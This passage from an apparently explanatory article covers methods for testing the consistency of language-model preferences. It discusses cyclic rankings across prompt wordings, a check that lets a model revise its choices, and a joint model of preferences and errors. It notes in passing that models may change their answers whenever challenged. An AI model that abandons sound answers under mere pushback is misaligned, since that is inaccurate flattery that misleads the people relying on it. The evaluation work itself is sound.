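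A model may also follow different consistent rankings under different wordings. If three wordings produce the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the pooled choices form a cycle, as in the moral parliament, even though each ranking is coherent. Recording results separately for each wording reveals this. Ajavi and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with values on which people disagree. For models with reasoning, 89% of the curves about life and species never fell, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom, on which the training data may contain conflicting views.

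Another check is to show the system the combined results of its choices and let it revise them. Models may change their answers whenever they are challenged, so the tester should do the same after good choices. In the working-time example, the system chose A and D in 82 of 200 runs and B and C in 30. If it switches to B and C in 70 of the 82 runs but abandons B and C in only 2 of the 30, the original choices of A and D were probably errors. If it instead abandons B and C in 25 of the 30, it is mostly reacting to the challenge.

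A statistical model can also estimate preferences and errors together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines fifteen types of choice task with repeated strategic games, and includes separate terms for a tendency to repeat past choices and for how far ahead a language model plans. This method depends on the assumed form of utility. If it adds up a separate utility for each choice, but the value of one choice to the system depends on another, it may misclassify a sensible joint choice as an error.
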